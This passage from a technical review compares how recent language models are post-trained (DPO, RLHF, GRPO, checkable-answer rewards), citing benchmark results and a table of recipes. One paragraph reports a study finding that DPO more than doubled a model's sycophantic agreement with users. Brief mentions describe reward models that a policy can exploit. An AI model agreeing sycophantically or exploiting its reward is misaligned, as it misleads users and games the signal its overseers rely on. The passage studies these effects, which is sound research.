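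To find out whether reinforcement learning makes the DPO stage unnecessary, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without DPO. The average score was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with both. Adding DPO to reinforcement learning thus raised the average by 2.2 points, though each figure comes from a single run. The result supports having a stage that learns from contrasts between good and bad responses, but it does not show that DPO is the best method for that stage, because no run used RLHF instead.

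Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also combined checkable rewards with scores from a language model, which judged responses to open-ended chat prompts. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on instructions that a program can check, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Training on the full mixture, including the chat prompts scored by the language model, avoided this trade-off.

### Where the gains stopped

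More preference data did not always help. In experiments for Olmo 3 Instruct, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles rose until DPO had seen about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising at that point. The researchers therefore tuned dataset size as they would the learning rate. Lambert and colleagues found that adding new prompts improved results, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. With 64,000 prompts, training on 383,000 pairs worked about as well as training on 64,000 pairs.

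The Olmo 3 Instruct team also used DPO to control style. Larger models and language-model judges both favour long responses, so the team kept only chat pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This made the model more concise but lowered its mathematics scores after DPO. After reinforcement learning, the concise version was the better model. Ettinger and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter model capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model can fit more reasoning within that limit.

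Average benchmark scores can hide damage to alignment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agrees with users sycophantically. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers did not remove the effect. Training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged led to less sycophancy than training only on pairs from a large and a small Qwen model, so the data caused at least part of the problem. A reward model fitted to the same pairs might also have learned to reward sycophancy.

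### Recipes from 2026

Some recent training recipes still include DPO. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, then an offline variant of DPO, then averaging the weights of several models. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, went through DPO after reinforcement learning instead of before it, and then through a final alignment stage.

Other developers go straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. The developers of Mellum 2 used a variant of GRPO and chose prompts whose answers a program could check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that checkable answers let them avoid using a reward model, whose noise might have dominated the training signal.

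NVIDIA used both kinds of reward to train *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), running reinforcement learning on checkable answers before and after RLHF. The reward model for RLHF is a large language model that reads two responses, describes their strengths and weaknesses, and scores them. NVIDIA trained it to match recorded preferences, most of them from people, and chose it over a Bradley-Terry reward model because this kind of model generalises better and is harder to exploit.

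NVIDIA also tested whether DPO could stop the model from trying to call software tools it did not have. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,000 problems, and the researchers marked a solution as rejected if it was wrong or called a missing tool. After only 50 updates, the rate of false tool calls on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 8.3% to 0.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%. NVIDIA still released the model without a DPO stage because reinforcement learning had achieved comparable results.

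In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF is the last of three reinforcement learning stages and is meant to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) merges RLHF with training in which a program checks the responses. Each response goes to either the checking program or a reward model, depending on the task.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar role for reward models in training the Chinese open-weight model of the same name. The training combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model, one of which gives steady scores but is easier for the policy to exploit. It also uses human-written responses to improve the model's style, for which other developers have used DPO.

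DeepSeek's current recipe fits neither DPO nor RLHF neatly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained more than ten specialist models, each with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. For tasks without checkable answers, the policy itself judges responses against written criteria, and it learns to judge and to answer at the same time. This takes the place of the usual reward model and needs only a small number of human annotations. DeepSeek then combines the specialists $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ into a single model by minimising

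$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i\big)$$

on responses that the new model $\pi$ writes, where the weights $w_i$ reflect the importance of each specialist. The specialists take the place of RLHF's ideal policy, so the final stage needs no reward.

| Model | Year | Training after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | RLHF with PPO |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | DPO, in six rounds |
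| Tülu 3 | 2024 | DPO, then PPO on checkable answers |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | DPO, then a GRPO variant on checkable answers and judged chat |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | Checkable answers, RLHF, checkable answers |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | DPO variant, then weight averaging |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | Checkable answers, software tasks, RLHF |
| Mellum 2 | 2026 | GRPO variant on checkable answers |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | GRPO for specialists, then distillation into one model |
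| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 2026 | Checkable answers and RLHF together |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2026 | Reinforcement learning, DPO, final alignment stage |

### Reasons other than quality

A released model shows that its training recipe can work, but not that another would have worked less well. Developers also have other reasons for their choices, most obviously computing time. Lambert and colleagues trained models with PPO and DPO on the same preference data, and PPO gave slightly lower average scores. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a fourteenfold difference in machine time. The researchers did not tune the reward model, and they thought PPO might do better with more effort. They had also used DPO to develop their data mixtures, which may have favoured DPO.

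Scores in their earlier tests depended heavily on settings. Across six configurations of a DPO variant that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, average scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. Standard DPO, tested in one configuration, scored 55.2, and PPO, tested in two, scored 54.5 and 55.5. If they had tried fewer configurations of the variant, they could easily have chosen PPO.

DPO's savings matter less to a developer who needs reinforcement learning anyway. Generating responses takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much computing to generate responses as to train on them for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, and about 14 times as much for the smaller model. A company that has already built a system for this can add a reward model for chat to it. Developers may therefore have moved back to reinforcement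 learning more because of the demand for reasoning models and software agents than because of any failure of DPO at alignment.

Habit also influences which method developers choose. EngGPT2's developers, for example, followed the approach of two earlier small models, SmolLM2 and SmolLM3. Published recipes are an unrepresentative sample, because the leading closed developers disclose little about how they train their models. Lambert and colleagues noted that on 20 November 2024, no developer had released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena.
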